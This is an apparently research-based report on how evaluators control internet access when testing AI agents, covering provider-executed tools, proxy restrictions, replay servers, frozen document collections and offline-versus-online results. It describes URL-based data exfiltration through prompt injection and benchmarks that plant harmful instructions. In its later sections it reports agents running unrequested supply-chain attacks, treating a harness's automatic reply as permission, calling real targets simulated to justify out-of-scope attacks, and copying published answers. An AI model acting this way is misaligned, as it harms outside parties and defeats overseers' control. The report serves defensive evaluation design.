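METR advises evaluators to treat enabling a provider-executed tool as granting network access, and to leave these tools off in high-risk tests unless the test is specifically about them. Hawk's `allow_domains` setting can't limit them, because they run on the provider's servers, which can reach the whole internet.

However, Hawk can refuse the model request that would use the tool. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes Middleman, a server that forwards model calls from the harness to the provider. If the platform's operator has turned on an optional restriction, Middleman rejects requests that do any of the following:

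- use the provider's web search, web fetch or URL context tool (the last of these reads pages whose addresses are in the prompt)
- give the provider's code-execution container network access
- refer to an image or file by its web address or file ID
- contain a type of content that Middleman doesn't recognise

Images are on the list because a request may contain only an image's address. The provider's servers then have to download the image from a host that the evaluator may never have approved. Requests that contain the image itself still work. Remote connectors don't appear in METR's summary of the restriction, so an evaluator should check METR's full list of rejected fields before relying on the restriction to block them.

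Middleman's error message identifies the rejected item but not the setting that would permit it. METR omits the setting because the model under evaluation may have made the request.

The restriction has several gaps. METR's *Security* states that it is off by default. When on, it covers only runs that have an overall isolation level of `strict` and use restricted credentials. These credentials let a run call only the models it declares, according to METR's *Running evaluations*. Marking one task as `strict` in a `standard` run isn't enough, because all the tasks share one access token. Hawk warns the evaluator about this at launch, but the model in that task can still use the provider's tools. An evaluator can also exempt a whole run with `allow_server_side_tools: true`.

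METR also explains how evaluators can bypass Middleman and call a provider directly with their own key, in which case Middleman can't reject their requests.

METR suggests that before turning it on, operators search Middleman's log for requests the restriction would have rejected, so that they know which runs will start to fail. The same search could show that models in supposedly offline tests had been using the web.

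### What a search query sends out

A search tool sends text written by the agent to somebody else's computer. The query in Anthropic's example, "claude shannon birth date", is harmless, but a query could also contain a confidential test question, part of a private file or a password. The query may go to a company other than the model provider. For example, the search tool in Anthropic's desktop app can send queries to Brave, Tavily or Exa.

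A web address can carry information in the same way. Willison (2025) describes a common attack in which an attacker tricks a model into putting private data in an address and requesting that address from the attacker's server. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns of this risk in cases where Claude handles sensitive data alongside material from untrusted sources. Anthropic also notes that a website's publisher may keep any information in the addresses that Claude requests.

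To reduce this risk, Anthropic lets its fetch tool open only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier results, not ones that Claude makes up. Willison considers this the most protective of the tool's built-in rules, but points out that the tool also accepts addresses from the results of client-side tools. In an agent evaluation, those results include the output of the agent's own commands, so the rule probably offers much less protection. Willison describes a domain allowlist as much stronger.

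### Why one page means many hosts

A simple fetch tool downloads one document, but a browser also automatically requests the images, fonts and scripts the page needs, often from other companies' servers. The scripts can contact more servers while the page is open, for example to load advertisements or record the visit.

If the agent opened the invented holiday service's website at `holidays.example.org` in a browser, the browser might also contact hosts the agent didn't choose. It might load scripts from `files.example.net` and fonts from `fonts.example.com`, and a script might then report the visit to `stats.example.com`.

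This makes it hard to write a narrow allowlist for a browser. If the evaluator lists only the main host, the page may load without its menus or buttons, and a capable agent may fail because the page is broken. Listing every host the page uses lets the agent contact several companies that have nothing to do with the task. The list may also go out of date when the site's owner changes a supplier.

Browsers also can't open encrypted sites through Hawk's proxy, so Hawk's `strict` allowlist is much better suited to a program that downloads data from one service than to an agent that browses ordinary websites.

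### Turning the tool off

The surest way to keep a provider's tools out of a test is to leave them out of the model requests. The evaluator should check the requests that the harness actually sends, because a complete agent program may add tools of its own. The sandbox still needs its own network block.

A model can still get text from web pages through search when page fetching is turned off. In Anthropic's example, the quotation accompanying the answer includes Shannon's date of birth, so the model didn't need to open the page separately. Search companies also keep copies of pages, so a result can contain text that the original site has since removed. Blocking that site on the sandbox's network doesn't remove the text from the search results.

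Anthropic's `max_uses` setting lets users limit the number of searches. A limit may save money, but a single search can be enough to find an answer.

Some evaluators leave web tools on and check how agents use them. *Evals that touch the network*, from agent-exam, describes a testing tool that neither blocks nor imitates an agent's web fetches, because whether and where the agent fetches is part of the behaviour under test. The evaluator can add a check on whether the agent used a web tool. This seems reasonable for testing whether an agent makes unnecessary requests, but it would be a poor safeguard in a hacking exercise because the check detects fetches without preventing them.

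### Limiting a search tool to named domains

If a task needs live search, the evaluator may be able to restrict the search to certain sites. Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools each accept a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked domains, but not both in the same request. As of October 2026, these lists follow different rules from Hawk's, in ways an evaluator might not expect.

An entry for `example.com` also covers subdomains such as `docs.example.com`, whereas Hawk's `strict` level would match only the exact name. Anthropic's search tool accepts entries with a path, such as `example.com/blog`. Its fetch tool checks only the domain, and an entry with a path never matches, so it permits no fetches if it is on an allowlist and blocks none if it is on a blocklist.

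If the answers are on a large site such as GitHub, an evaluator can block one project's pages by path to keep them out of the search results, but the fetch tool can still open them. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to block all of GitHub for the fetch tool, including any useful documentation there.

Domain limits control which sites the results come from, but the provider still receives whatever the agent types in its query. The permitted sites may also contain the answers, as with the agent that found PubMedQA's source articles on PubMed.

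### Test sites and fixed collections

A browser doesn't need the internet if the designers put the websites inside the test. The agent's browser runs in one container and the sites run in others, with no outside connection. Requests from the pages' scripts to outside hosts fail, so the designers have to supply everything the pages need. They also have to check that the browser works in the sandbox. For example, METR warns that the browser engine Chromium can't use its built-in sandbox on Hawk's Nitro virtual machines. The designers can start it without that protection or run the task on another type of sandbox.

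This arrangement protects real websites from the agent, but the score measures how well the agent uses the test sites and may not carry over to real sites that behave differently.

For research tasks, designers can replace web search with a search over a fixed collection of documents. Queries then stay within the evaluator's systems if the search software also runs there. Some search software sends each query to an outside service to rank the documents, so using it would still count as internet access.

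A fixed collection can still reveal answers, either in a full document or in a short extract in the search results. Designers should therefore search the collection for the test's questions and answers before using it. Unlike a live search engine, the collection doesn't change after that check unless someone edits it.

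## How can recorded data replace a live source?

An evaluator can keep a test offline and still give the agent outside material, either by copying it beforehand or by building something that behaves like the original. More elaborate substitutes let the agent do more, but they take longer to build and can fail in more ways.

| Form | What the agent can do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files placed in the sandbox | Read and search them with ordinary commands | The agent doesn't have to find or request anything |
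| Recorded responses from a web service | Send requests that somebody recorded earlier | Any other request has no answer |
| Archived web pages | Open pages in a browser and click on them | Parts of the site that nobody recorded are missing |
| A frozen collection with its own search tool | Search with any query and read the results | Newer documents are missing |
| Working copies or simulations of sites | Change things, such as placing an order, and see the result | The imitation may behave differently from the original |

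### Files placed in the sandbox

If the date-sorting program only needs to know this year's public holidays, a saved list in its folder is enough. Local package files work the same way. The designer should note where and when they got the list so somebody can update it later. The harness should also keep its own copy for scoring, because an agent that can edit the list could make a wrong program appear correct.

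A file of recorded data is a poor substitute if the task is to write code that calls the holiday service, because the agent would never have to build a request or handle an error. That task needs a substitute that responds to requests.

### Recording and replaying a web service

A designer can record the real service's responses before the test and replay them during it. The procedure has five steps:

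1. Capture the traffic. A person or a trusted script sends the live service every request that the task is likely to need, through a program that saves each request with its response. The agent under test takes no part, because the connection is open.
2. Remove secrets and answers. A saved request may contain a key or a login cookie, and a response may contain an account name. The designer replaces these with dummy values and checks that no response gives away the task's answer.
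3. Define which parts of a request must match. For the holiday service, the method, host, path and year matter. The time of the request and the name of the program that sent it don't.
4. Replay. A small server inside the test receives each request, looks for a match and returns the stored response. The service's host name has to lead to this server, and programs in the sandbox have to trust its certificate.
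5. Fail visibly when no recording matches. The server returns an error and logs the request for the evaluator.

A stored request and response for the invented service might look like this, with most of the holidays left out:

```json
{
  "recorded_at": "2026-09-14T10:02:00Z",
  "request": {
    "method": "GET",
    "host": "holidays.example.org",
    "path": "/v1/holidays/GB",
    "query": {"year": "2026"}
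  },
  "response": {
    "status": 200,
    "body": [
      {"date": "2026-01-01", "name": "New Year's Day"},
      {"date": "2026-12-25", "name": "Christmas Day"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The rule that matches requests to recorded responses has to ignore the time of the request, or nothing will ever match. It also has to compare the year the agent asks for. Otherwise, an agent that asks for the 2027 holidays will get those for 2026, and its program may then fail for a reason nobody notices.

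If the server answered the request for 2027 with an empty list or "not found", the agent might reasonably conclude that the service has no data for that year. An error saying that no recording exists is clearer and saves the agent from retrying, but it also reveals that the service is an imitation. Where that matters, the server can send an ordinary "service unavailable" message and log the real reason.

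When a request matches no recording, some recording tools can send it to the live service and save the response. This is convenient during capture, but in a test it would give the agent a route to the internet, as would a package mirror that fetches files on demand. The replay server should therefore have no outside connection.

Replay works best for requests that only read data. If an agent adds an item to a shopping basket and then asks to see the basket, the stored response shows the basket as it was during recording, which may be empty. A designer can record a sequence of responses so that the reply changes after the item is added, but this helps only if the agent acts in the same order as in the recording.

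### How small gaps add up

A recording that covers nearly every request can still fail in most runs. If a run makes 20 requests, and each independently has a 95% chance of being in the recording, the chance of meeting no gap is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358, or about 36%

Nearly two-thirds of runs would therefore have at least one missing response. The table shows the share of runs with no missing responses in other cases.

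| Requests in a run | 95% recorded | 99% recorded | 99.9% recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Real requests aren't independent. An agent that tries an approach the designer didn't foresee will probably make several requests in a row that have no recorded response, while one that follows the expected route may make none. Because these gaps cluster in certain runs, more runs have no gaps than the formula predicts for the same overall coverage. A gap also doesn't always ruin a run, since the agent may find another way to get the data.

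Gaps in the recorded data can make comparisons unfair if they affect some models more than others. If the designer records only the requests that one model makes during trial runs, the recording will suit that model better than one that works differently. It is safer to use several agents in the trial runs, and to report in how many scored runs an agent requested something that wasn't recorded. When the designer fills the gaps, recording everything again on the same day avoids mixing old and new data.

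### Archived web pages

A browser needs many more recorded responses than a program that calls one service, because one page can load files from many hosts. A web archive file stores these responses together, including the page's text, scripts and images, as well as the network replies its scripts received.

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses web archive (WARC) files to test agents on short browser tasks, such as choosing a date from a calendar or replying to a comment. The 438 tasks use recordings of real sites, including GitHub and Google Earth, as well as pages that a language model wrote. Each run gets its own copy of the recording, so nothing the agent types reaches the real site. At the end of most tasks, a short program checks the page or the agent's answer.

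The archives have gaps. An interaction that nobody recorded works only if the page's stored scripts can produce the result by themselves, and the replay server shows an error when a page's files are missing. Designers often can't archive sites that block automated visitors. Some pages request files from addresses that contain the current time, a random number or a session ID. These addresses change on every visit, so the replay software must ignore the changing part when it matches requests to recorded files.

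Archives suit these tasks because a person can complete each one in at most 20 actions, so an agent has little chance to leave the recorded part of a site. A task that involved exploring a whole shop would be much harder to record.

Most of the models did worse on recorded real sites than on the invented pages. GPT-5 completed 72.7% of the development tasks on invented pages and 61.7% of those on real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.0, the best model tested, completed 84.3% and 81.7%. Its score fell to 64.8% on a separate test set that used only real sites, so the choice of tasks seems to matter as well as the kind of page. Neither comparison shows how the agents would have performed on the live sites.

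### Frozen collections with their own search tools

Recorded responses are of little use for web search, because an agent can phrase a query in countless ways and few would match a recording. A fixed collection of documents with its own search tool can handle any query.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a collection for BrowseComp, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 found leaked answers. BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but not the pages that support them. The researchers gave the questions and answers to OpenAI's o3, which searched the web for evidence for each part of a question, and student annotators checked what it found. To make searching harder, the researchers added distracting pages, which they collected by splitting each question into about seven simpler ones and saving up to 100 search results for each.

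The benchmark lost questions because pages were missing. Of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, o3 gave no usable evidence for 124. The researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't capture at least one of the pages cited. A further 175 failed the human check, mostly because the evidence was incomplete and the annotators couldn't find more. The final benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, after more than 400 hours of work by 14 students.

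The 830 surviving questions may be easier than the original 1,266 because their evidence could be found and saved, so an agent's score on them is not directly comparable with a score on the full set using live search. To measure the effect of replacing live search with recorded data, an evaluator would have to run the same agent on the 830 questions both ways.

Chen and colleagues checked that the collection contains what an agent needs. When they gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions, and people confirmed that the documents were sufficient for the rest. This check is useful for any frozen collection because it distinguishes failures caused by missing evidence from those caused by poor searching.

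The search tool had a large effect on scores. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with one that uses a neural network to compare meanings. Claude Opus 4 rose from 15.5% to 36.1% with the same change. By default, the tool showed only the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. A score on a frozen collection therefore depends on both the agent and its search tool, so evaluators should publish the tool's settings with the result.

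A collection built around the test's questions may also be easier to search than the web. Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection to about 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times the original number (their paper gives the increase as roughly tenfold), and reran two agents, neither of which had scored above 10.4%. With the neural search tool, one agent's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and the other's fell to 8.3%, while both scores rose slightly with keyword search. The neural tool still outperformed keyword search, which supports using the smaller collection to compare search tools. The rerun is weaker evidence about agents as capable as GPT-5.

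Newer collections are far larger. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark that draws on 553 million web documents, which other researchers gathered for a different purpose. Even this collection lacked evidence for some questions, and the benchmark's designers kept a question only if the collection covered every step needed to answer it.

An agent doesn't always need a search engine to use a document collection. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes tests in which some agents searched the BrowseComp-Plus documents through an offline search engine, while others read the same documents as plain files with terminal commands.

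### News up to a chosen date

A frozen collection goes out of date, which matters much more for a question about next month's election than for one about medieval history. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) made the passing of time part of the test. Agents had to forecast 330 real events from January to March 2026, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister, using only news from before the simulated date.

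The collection contains 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. About 7.12 million are available when the simulation starts, on 24 December 2025. Each time the agent chooses to advance a day, the environment adds that day's articles. The agent can read them in dated folders or use a local search tool that never returns anything dated after the simulated date.

Goel and colleagues also closed off several other ways for the agents to get information about future events. The sandbox could connect only to the model provider, and the researchers blocked the agent programs' own tools for searching and fetching web pages. For the search tool, they chose a neural network that had finished training in mid-2025, because one trained on later events might have ranked the right articles higher. They also removed questions that a model with web search could have answered with certainty before 2026.

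They built their own collection after trying a live search service with a date filter. In one run, with the simulated date set to 30 January, an agent searched Brave for the favourites in the women's downhill race at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a wiki page dated 9 January that named the three medallists. The race took place in February, so the page must have changed after its listed date.

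*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes Brave's date filter more favourably, as "quite reliable", but its forecasting system still needs a second filter to check each result's content for later information. Both accounts could be right, because a filter that usually works can still let through the answer to some questions. A saved copy of an article avoids this problem because nobody can update it.

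*FutureSim* also directly measures the effect of stale data. GPT-5.5 ended with an accuracy of 24.8% when new articles arrived daily, but only 17.9% when Goel and colleagues stopped adding articles after the first day. Missing up to three months of news thus lowered its accuracy by more than a quarter. Forecasting is close to a worst case, and accuracy should drop much less on tasks that rely on settled facts.

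Even with daily updates, the collection was incomplete. On the Nepal question, GPT-5.5's forecasts changed in much the same way as a public betting market's, but slightly later. Goel and colleagues attribute the delay to the age of their sources and the lack of social media posts.

This kind of replay works because a forecast doesn't change the news. If the agent could buy shares or email a minister, the designers would have to work out what would have happened in response, which they couldn't learn from the saved articles.

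### Working copies of services

When an agent's actions need to have consequences, designers can build a service that keeps track of them, such as a copy of a shop with a database that can add items to the basket, take orders and reduce the stock. The evaluator must reset it between runs, or one agent's order will still be there when the next agent starts. Srivastava and colleagues list this lack of separation between tasks as a weakness of WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on simulated websites. They also point out that adding a site to their own benchmark takes only a new recording.

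*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled imitations of websites, email, messaging and other online services to test agents that do office work. The imitations respond to the agent and record what it sends. Each of the 328 cases gives the agent an ordinary job, such as compiling a staff manual, and places a harmful instruction in something it handles, such as a file or web page. All the passwords and private data are invented.

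These records let the researchers judge an agent's behaviour separately from its work. They tested 20 combinations of agent program and model in 6,560 runs. In 4,461 runs (68.0%), the agent did something the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe. It still produced the required document in 4,344 of those runs, so a test that checked only the document would have missed nearly all the unsafe behaviour.

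However, Zhou and colleagues left the containers' outbound internet access open, even though the tasks didn't tell agents to use it and calls to the models went through a separate relay. Invented passwords limit the damage if an agent sends them to a stranger, but they don't prevent it from contacting a real system. This is a particular concern because 35 of the cases try to provoke uncontrolled communication with the outside. The imitation services also can't record requests sent elsewhere, although the agent's command history may show them. A network rule permitting only the relay and the imitation services would have blocked these requests, provided that no task needed other access.

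AISI later tested models' hacking ability on Zero Energy, a simulation of a company's internal network, and said it ran every evaluation with the internet off (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

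Unlike the agents in AISI's July tests, those in Zero Energy couldn't download tools. They built or repaired their own, according to the AISI technical report quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A hard hacking exercise for models this capable evidently doesn't always need live downloads.

Zero Energy also shows that an imitation can contain mistakes. An error in the network's set-up gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, which made the exercise easier. AISI had to turn off some Windows security features that didn't work well in its virtual machines. The simulated company had no real users, cloud services or human defenders, so success there is limited evidence about attacks on real companies.

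### An internet written by other models

AISI wanted to know whether newer models would repeat the worst behaviour from its July incident, a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use. Building a convincing copy of the public internet would be impractical, so *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to imitate everything the agent could reach. When the agent ran a command, another model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote the output. The test involved no real network or software project.

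The researchers used a model to write 100 scenarios. In each, the agent faced a difficult hacking exercise, its earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be open by accident. Most runs began with a summary of those attempts, so the researchers could study the late stages of a long test without running it from the start. They ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

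In results AISI announced on 28 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but Souly and colleagues tested it on fewer scenarios. They regard the rates as lower bounds because some runs ended while the agent was still working towards an attack.

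These rates don't predict how often the models would attack outsiders in ordinary evaluations, because the researchers had told the model that wrote the scenarios which situations were likely to provoke this behaviour. Comparing the models is more informative, since they faced similar situations.

A simulation also lets evaluators easily change one detail and rerun the test. Souly and colleagues took the 10 scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same 10 scenarios, the agent asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The harness always sent its standard automatic reply, which told the agent to continue using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs the agent treated this as approval. Inspect's standard agent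 sends the same reply in real evaluations, so evaluators have a reason to change the wording before they run a test with a live connection.

A replay server gives exact answers, but only to requests it has stored. A model that imitates the internet can answer any request, but it may contradict itself. It also fills every gap with something plausible instead of failing visibly, so the evaluator has to look for errors in the transcripts.

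### When the agent notices the imitation

An agent that realises it is in a simulation may behave differently than it would in the real world. Souly and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their results. GPT-6 Astra often discussed whether parts of its environment were real and correctly pointed out some mistakes. It sometimes justified attacking something out of scope by saying that the environment was simulated. It raised the question more often than the older models, which may explain part of its higher attack rate.

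The researchers had seen this problem in earlier versions of the test and tried to make the simulation more convincing. They gave the simulating model tools for details it tended to get wrong, such as hashes, which are codes calculated from a file's contents. If the agent spotted a mistake, the simulating model could go back and write a better reply. They also gave it more turns for these corrections and warned it about mistakes it had made before.

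It is unclear how much the agent's suspicions influenced its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked targets it had called probably real. Some of its evidence was wrong. It once declared a hash fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the hash had 64. The researchers suggest that the agent may have been using the simulation as an excuse for something it would have done anyway. Agents in Anthropic's incidents also described real systems as simulated.

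Evaluators can also miss an agent's suspicions. AISI's software sometimes overlooked them when it analysed a whole GPT-6 Astra transcript, because the model's written reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. Souly and colleagues now have the software assess each message and each block of reasoning separately.

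## What is lost when an agent is tested offline?

Recorded data and simulated services let an evaluator test an agent offline, but the agent then lacks the internet access it would have in real use. Programmers look things up online, and attackers download tools and read about their targets. An agent that fails a test offline might pass it with a connection, so an offline score can understate what the model can do.

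### The case for live access

Underestimating an agent by testing it offline matters most when someone uses the score to make a safety decision. Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards to any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking exercises. A new model completes 40% of them offline but would complete 55% with internet access. The developer releases it without the stronger safeguards, even though anyone who misuses it will have internet access.

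AISI allowed open internet access in its cyber tests because it wanted the conditions to reflect what a capable human attacker could do and because the agents needed to download tools. It says that such access, with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off, had been common practice in evaluations of advanced models.

After agents used that connection against real people in July 2026, AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. It still wants realistic cyber ranges, but it is building finer network controls into them, which it says all its other evaluations already had. Internet access is no longer the default at AISI, and evaluators must now justify it.

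This trade-off gets harder as models improve. A more capable agent can probably do more with an internet connection, so an offline test may miss more of its ability, but the agent can also do more damage online.

### Experiments with and without search

Few published experiments test the same agent with and without internet access. The two closest from 2026, neither of which involves hacking, compare agents with and without search tools. That is a narrower comparison than one between an open and a closed sandbox network.

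*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 4 to 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted every task eight times with search and eight times without, for 2,080 runs in total. The search tools used a saved copy of the web from 1 October 2026. The sandbox had no network access in either case, so agents with search could read pages but not download packages, code or data.

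Search had no measurable effect on the average score, and no single task showed a statistically significant difference after correction for testing 26 tasks at once. However, few agents searched unless told to, so this result measures the effect of offering search rather than using it. In a follow-up on five of the tasks, the researchers told Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research earlier work before writing any code. Nearly all of these runs used the web, but there was still no measurable average effect. Five tasks are a small sample, and the comparison runs without search took place two days later.

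Cole and colleagues also reviewed 363 runs in which agents used the web. What the agents found changed the final product in 110 runs, and the reviewers judged that it helped in 72. But of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached a final product, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline runs, so the models could often come up with them unaided. The choice of tasks probably reduced the effect of search too. A task qualifies for the benchmark only if a lot of engineering remains after someone adapts existing public work, so agents had little chance of finding a ready-made solution.

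The time limit made a clearer difference. Using the full limit instead of half of it raised Opus 5.5's average score by 10.0 points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 12.5) and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 4.0 points (0.3 to 7.6). An evaluator worried about underestimating a model should check the time limit as well as the network.

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, found a small benefit from search. Their 500 coding tasks often require information from outside the project. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without tools for searching the web and fetching pages, while a blocklist kept them away from the original solutions. Seven of the eight scored higher with search, and the average gain across all eight was about 1.6 points out of 100. It varied with the type of task:

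| Type of task | Tasks | Average change with search, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a bug using information from another project | 200 | +1.3 |
| Fix a bug that requires specialist scientific knowledge | 72 | +3.4 |
| Adapt a project to a new version of a dependency | 178 | +1.3 |
| Build a project from a written specification | 50 | +0.6 |

The main results have no confidence intervals. Among the 72 specialist tasks, a gain of 3.4 points means each model solved two or three more on average. With search, scores rose in 20 of the 32 pairings of a model with a type of task, fell in 10 and stayed the same in two. In one failed run, the agent looked up a newer version of the web framework Django than the project supported, then wrote code that didn't work with the project's older tests.

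Chen and colleagues' blocklist covered shell commands as well as search results, which suggests that the sandbox had some internet access of its own. If the agents without search tools also had this access, they weren't offline, and the comparison may understate how much agents lose on a closed network.

The same researchers report a larger gain for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, which improved from 48.48 to 56.65 when they gave it a prompt that encouraged searching. This gain didn't come from adding internet access, since Codex could search with either prompt, but the new prompt made it search about 2.8 times as often. An agent may therefore leave a connection largely unused, so a test with live access doesn't necessarily show the most a model can do.

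### Other evidence, and how many runs a comparison needs

To look for ability lost offline, Liu and colleagues read transcripts of 683 offline runs on documentation tasks for which no agent had produced an acceptable edit. The sandbox had blocked network requests in 73 of these runs, but in 63 of those 73 the agent didn't need the network to write a correct edit. In the other 10, or 1.5% of the 683, the agent had tried to fetch outside evidence that a correct edit required. More runs may have needed such evidence, because agents that expected to be offline may not have tried to fetch it.

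Search helps much more on factual questions. The agents Han and colleagues tested did far better on HLE and SimpleQA with search than without it.

There is less evidence about hacking. The strongest models succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy network, but AISI ran that exercise only offline, so there is no score with internet access for comparison.

A comparison also needs many runs to detect a small difference. If an agent passes about half the time, the number of independent runs needed in each setting is roughly:

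n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 3.92 ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference between the two pass rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of 20 percentage points requires 98 runs in each setting, and detecting one of 5 points requires about 1,570. Using the same tasks in both settings can reduce the number of runs needed. Even so, AISI's July tests, with 122 runs spread over seven models and two exercises, would have been far too small to detect a modest effect.

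### Three reasons for a lower score offline

An agent that does worse offline may lack knowledge, lack tools, or have a task that is impossible without internet access. Evaluators can often tell which from the transcripts.

| Cause | Typical sign | Repair that keeps the connection closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing knowledge | The agent guesses a fact or tries to look it up | Manuals in the sandbox, or a frozen collection with a search tool |
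| Missing tools | A program isn't there, or an install fails | Tools built into the image, or a frozen package mirror |
| Impossible task | Even a known correct solution fails | A replayed or imitated service, or a corrected task |

Missing knowledge can reduce an agent's performance slightly or severely, depending on what else the agent has. *NetAgent* (2026) reports the effect of removing a store of knowledge about attacks from an agent that detects them in network traffic. The agent's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by 5.39 points when it still had trained classifiers, but by 68.94 points in a setting without them. This experiment didn't involve the internet, but blocking internet access could have a similar effect if the agent would otherwise have looked the information up.

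This cause is the hardest to fix completely because designers have to guess what an agent will look up. Ordinary manuals may cover much of it. In one of Cole and colleagues' runs, Opus 5.5 already had a plan for a faster program and needed only the exact syntax of an instruction. It looked this up and had a faster working version nine minutes later. In other runs, GPT-6.1 Sol lacked some function definitions for the database DuckDB. Designers can find such gaps by reading trial runs, then add the relevant pages to the sandbox.

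Missing tools are easier to supply. *WirelessBench* (2026) reports that an agent's accuracy on a set of wireless-network problems fell from 81.78% to 62.44% without its specialist tools. That wasn't an internet test either, but it shows how much an agent's performance can depend on its tools. Designers can install the tools an agent is likely to need beforehand and provide a package mirror for the rest. This would largely meet AISI's need to let agents download tools, though not its wish to match everything a human attacker could do. Most of the blocked requests that Liu and colleagues found were also for set-up or checking work, such as installing dependencies or running a formatter.

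If the closed network makes a task impossible, every agent fails and the score doesn't measure skill. For example, the agent repairing the date-sorting program would fail if the hidden tests called the live holiday service. Designers can detect this by running a known correct solution in the closed sandbox before the test, and can then replay the service's responses or change the tests. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. These checks also make a test safer, since several of the agents that reached outside systems in 2026 had first lost their intended target.

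Even with these fixes, the agent still lacks what only the live internet can provide, such as current information and contact with real people. For example, a human attacker might trick a company's employees. An evaluator shouldn't let an agent try that on strangers, even if it would make the test more realistic, so the evaluator would have to use a simulation or consenting participants instead.

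### When the live web is the subject

Some tasks require an agent to find out what is on the web now. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag for a day's backpacking for under $75 or choosing a studio flat to rent. The tasks have no fixed answers, so the scoring software checks an agent's claims against the pages it cites, as they appear at the time of scoring.

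When the researchers rescored the same answers, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30 days. They attribute the fall to changes on the cited pages, where prices or availability may no longer match the agent's answers.

If an evaluator saved the pages and ran the same tasks offline, the score would measure how well an agent compares bags in an old catalogue, but not whether its user could still buy the one it recommends. *WebRetriever* (2026) makes the related criticism that tests using saved pages struggle to capture how agents explore websites and cope with changes. It notes that recent benchmarks for web agents have increasingly moved to live sites.

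Live tests can still give fair comparisons if evaluators plan the timing. Huang and colleagues ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and scored all the answers from each round at about the same time. They found no systematic decline, and the changes between rounds were small compared with the differences between agents.

### When online scores overstate skill

A higher score with a connection doesn't prove that the offline test underestimated the agent. The difference between the two scores combines several effects:

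online score − offline score = useful help + copied answers − harm from misleading results

Much of the difference between an agent's online and offline scores can come from copying. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* experiment, a frontier model had copied published solutions on some tasks, and its passes on those tasks fell by about a third when GitHub was blocked. A reader who didn't know about the copying might have mistaken that drop for ability that the block was hiding.

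Liu and colleagues kept their test offline for this reason. About 31% of runs with web access had retrieved the original change, while agents looked for evidence they really needed in only 1.5% of the audited offline runs. The two sets of runs aren't directly comparable, but web access would probably have spoiled far more results than it improved.

Which error is worse depends on the skill. If a score overstates a model's ability to hack, the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If it overstates the ability to repair security flaws, people may trust the model with flaws that nobody has fixed before, when it has no existing fix to copy.

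### Adding realism in stages

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in July 2026, it called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access in pre-release tests against the risks. It pointed out that developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. In a live test, an agent may therefore reveal an unexpected ability by using it on somebody else's system. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations have no internet connection.

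A reasonable answer is to add realism in stages, and to open the connection only for questions that a closed test can't settle.

The first stage is a simulation with no outside connection, stocked with the tools and documents the agent is likely to need. If the agent does well enough to require stronger safeguards, the evaluator can stop, because a live test is unlikely to make the result less worrying. If it does badly, the evaluator can look for missing tools and impossible tasks, fix them and run the test again. Search over a saved copy of the web also belongs in this stage. In an audit of the service Cole and colleagues used, 4 of 600 search sessions returned material that was too new or had no clear date. A simulated internet can also give some warning of how the agent might behave with a real connection, although the agent may notice that the internet is simulated.

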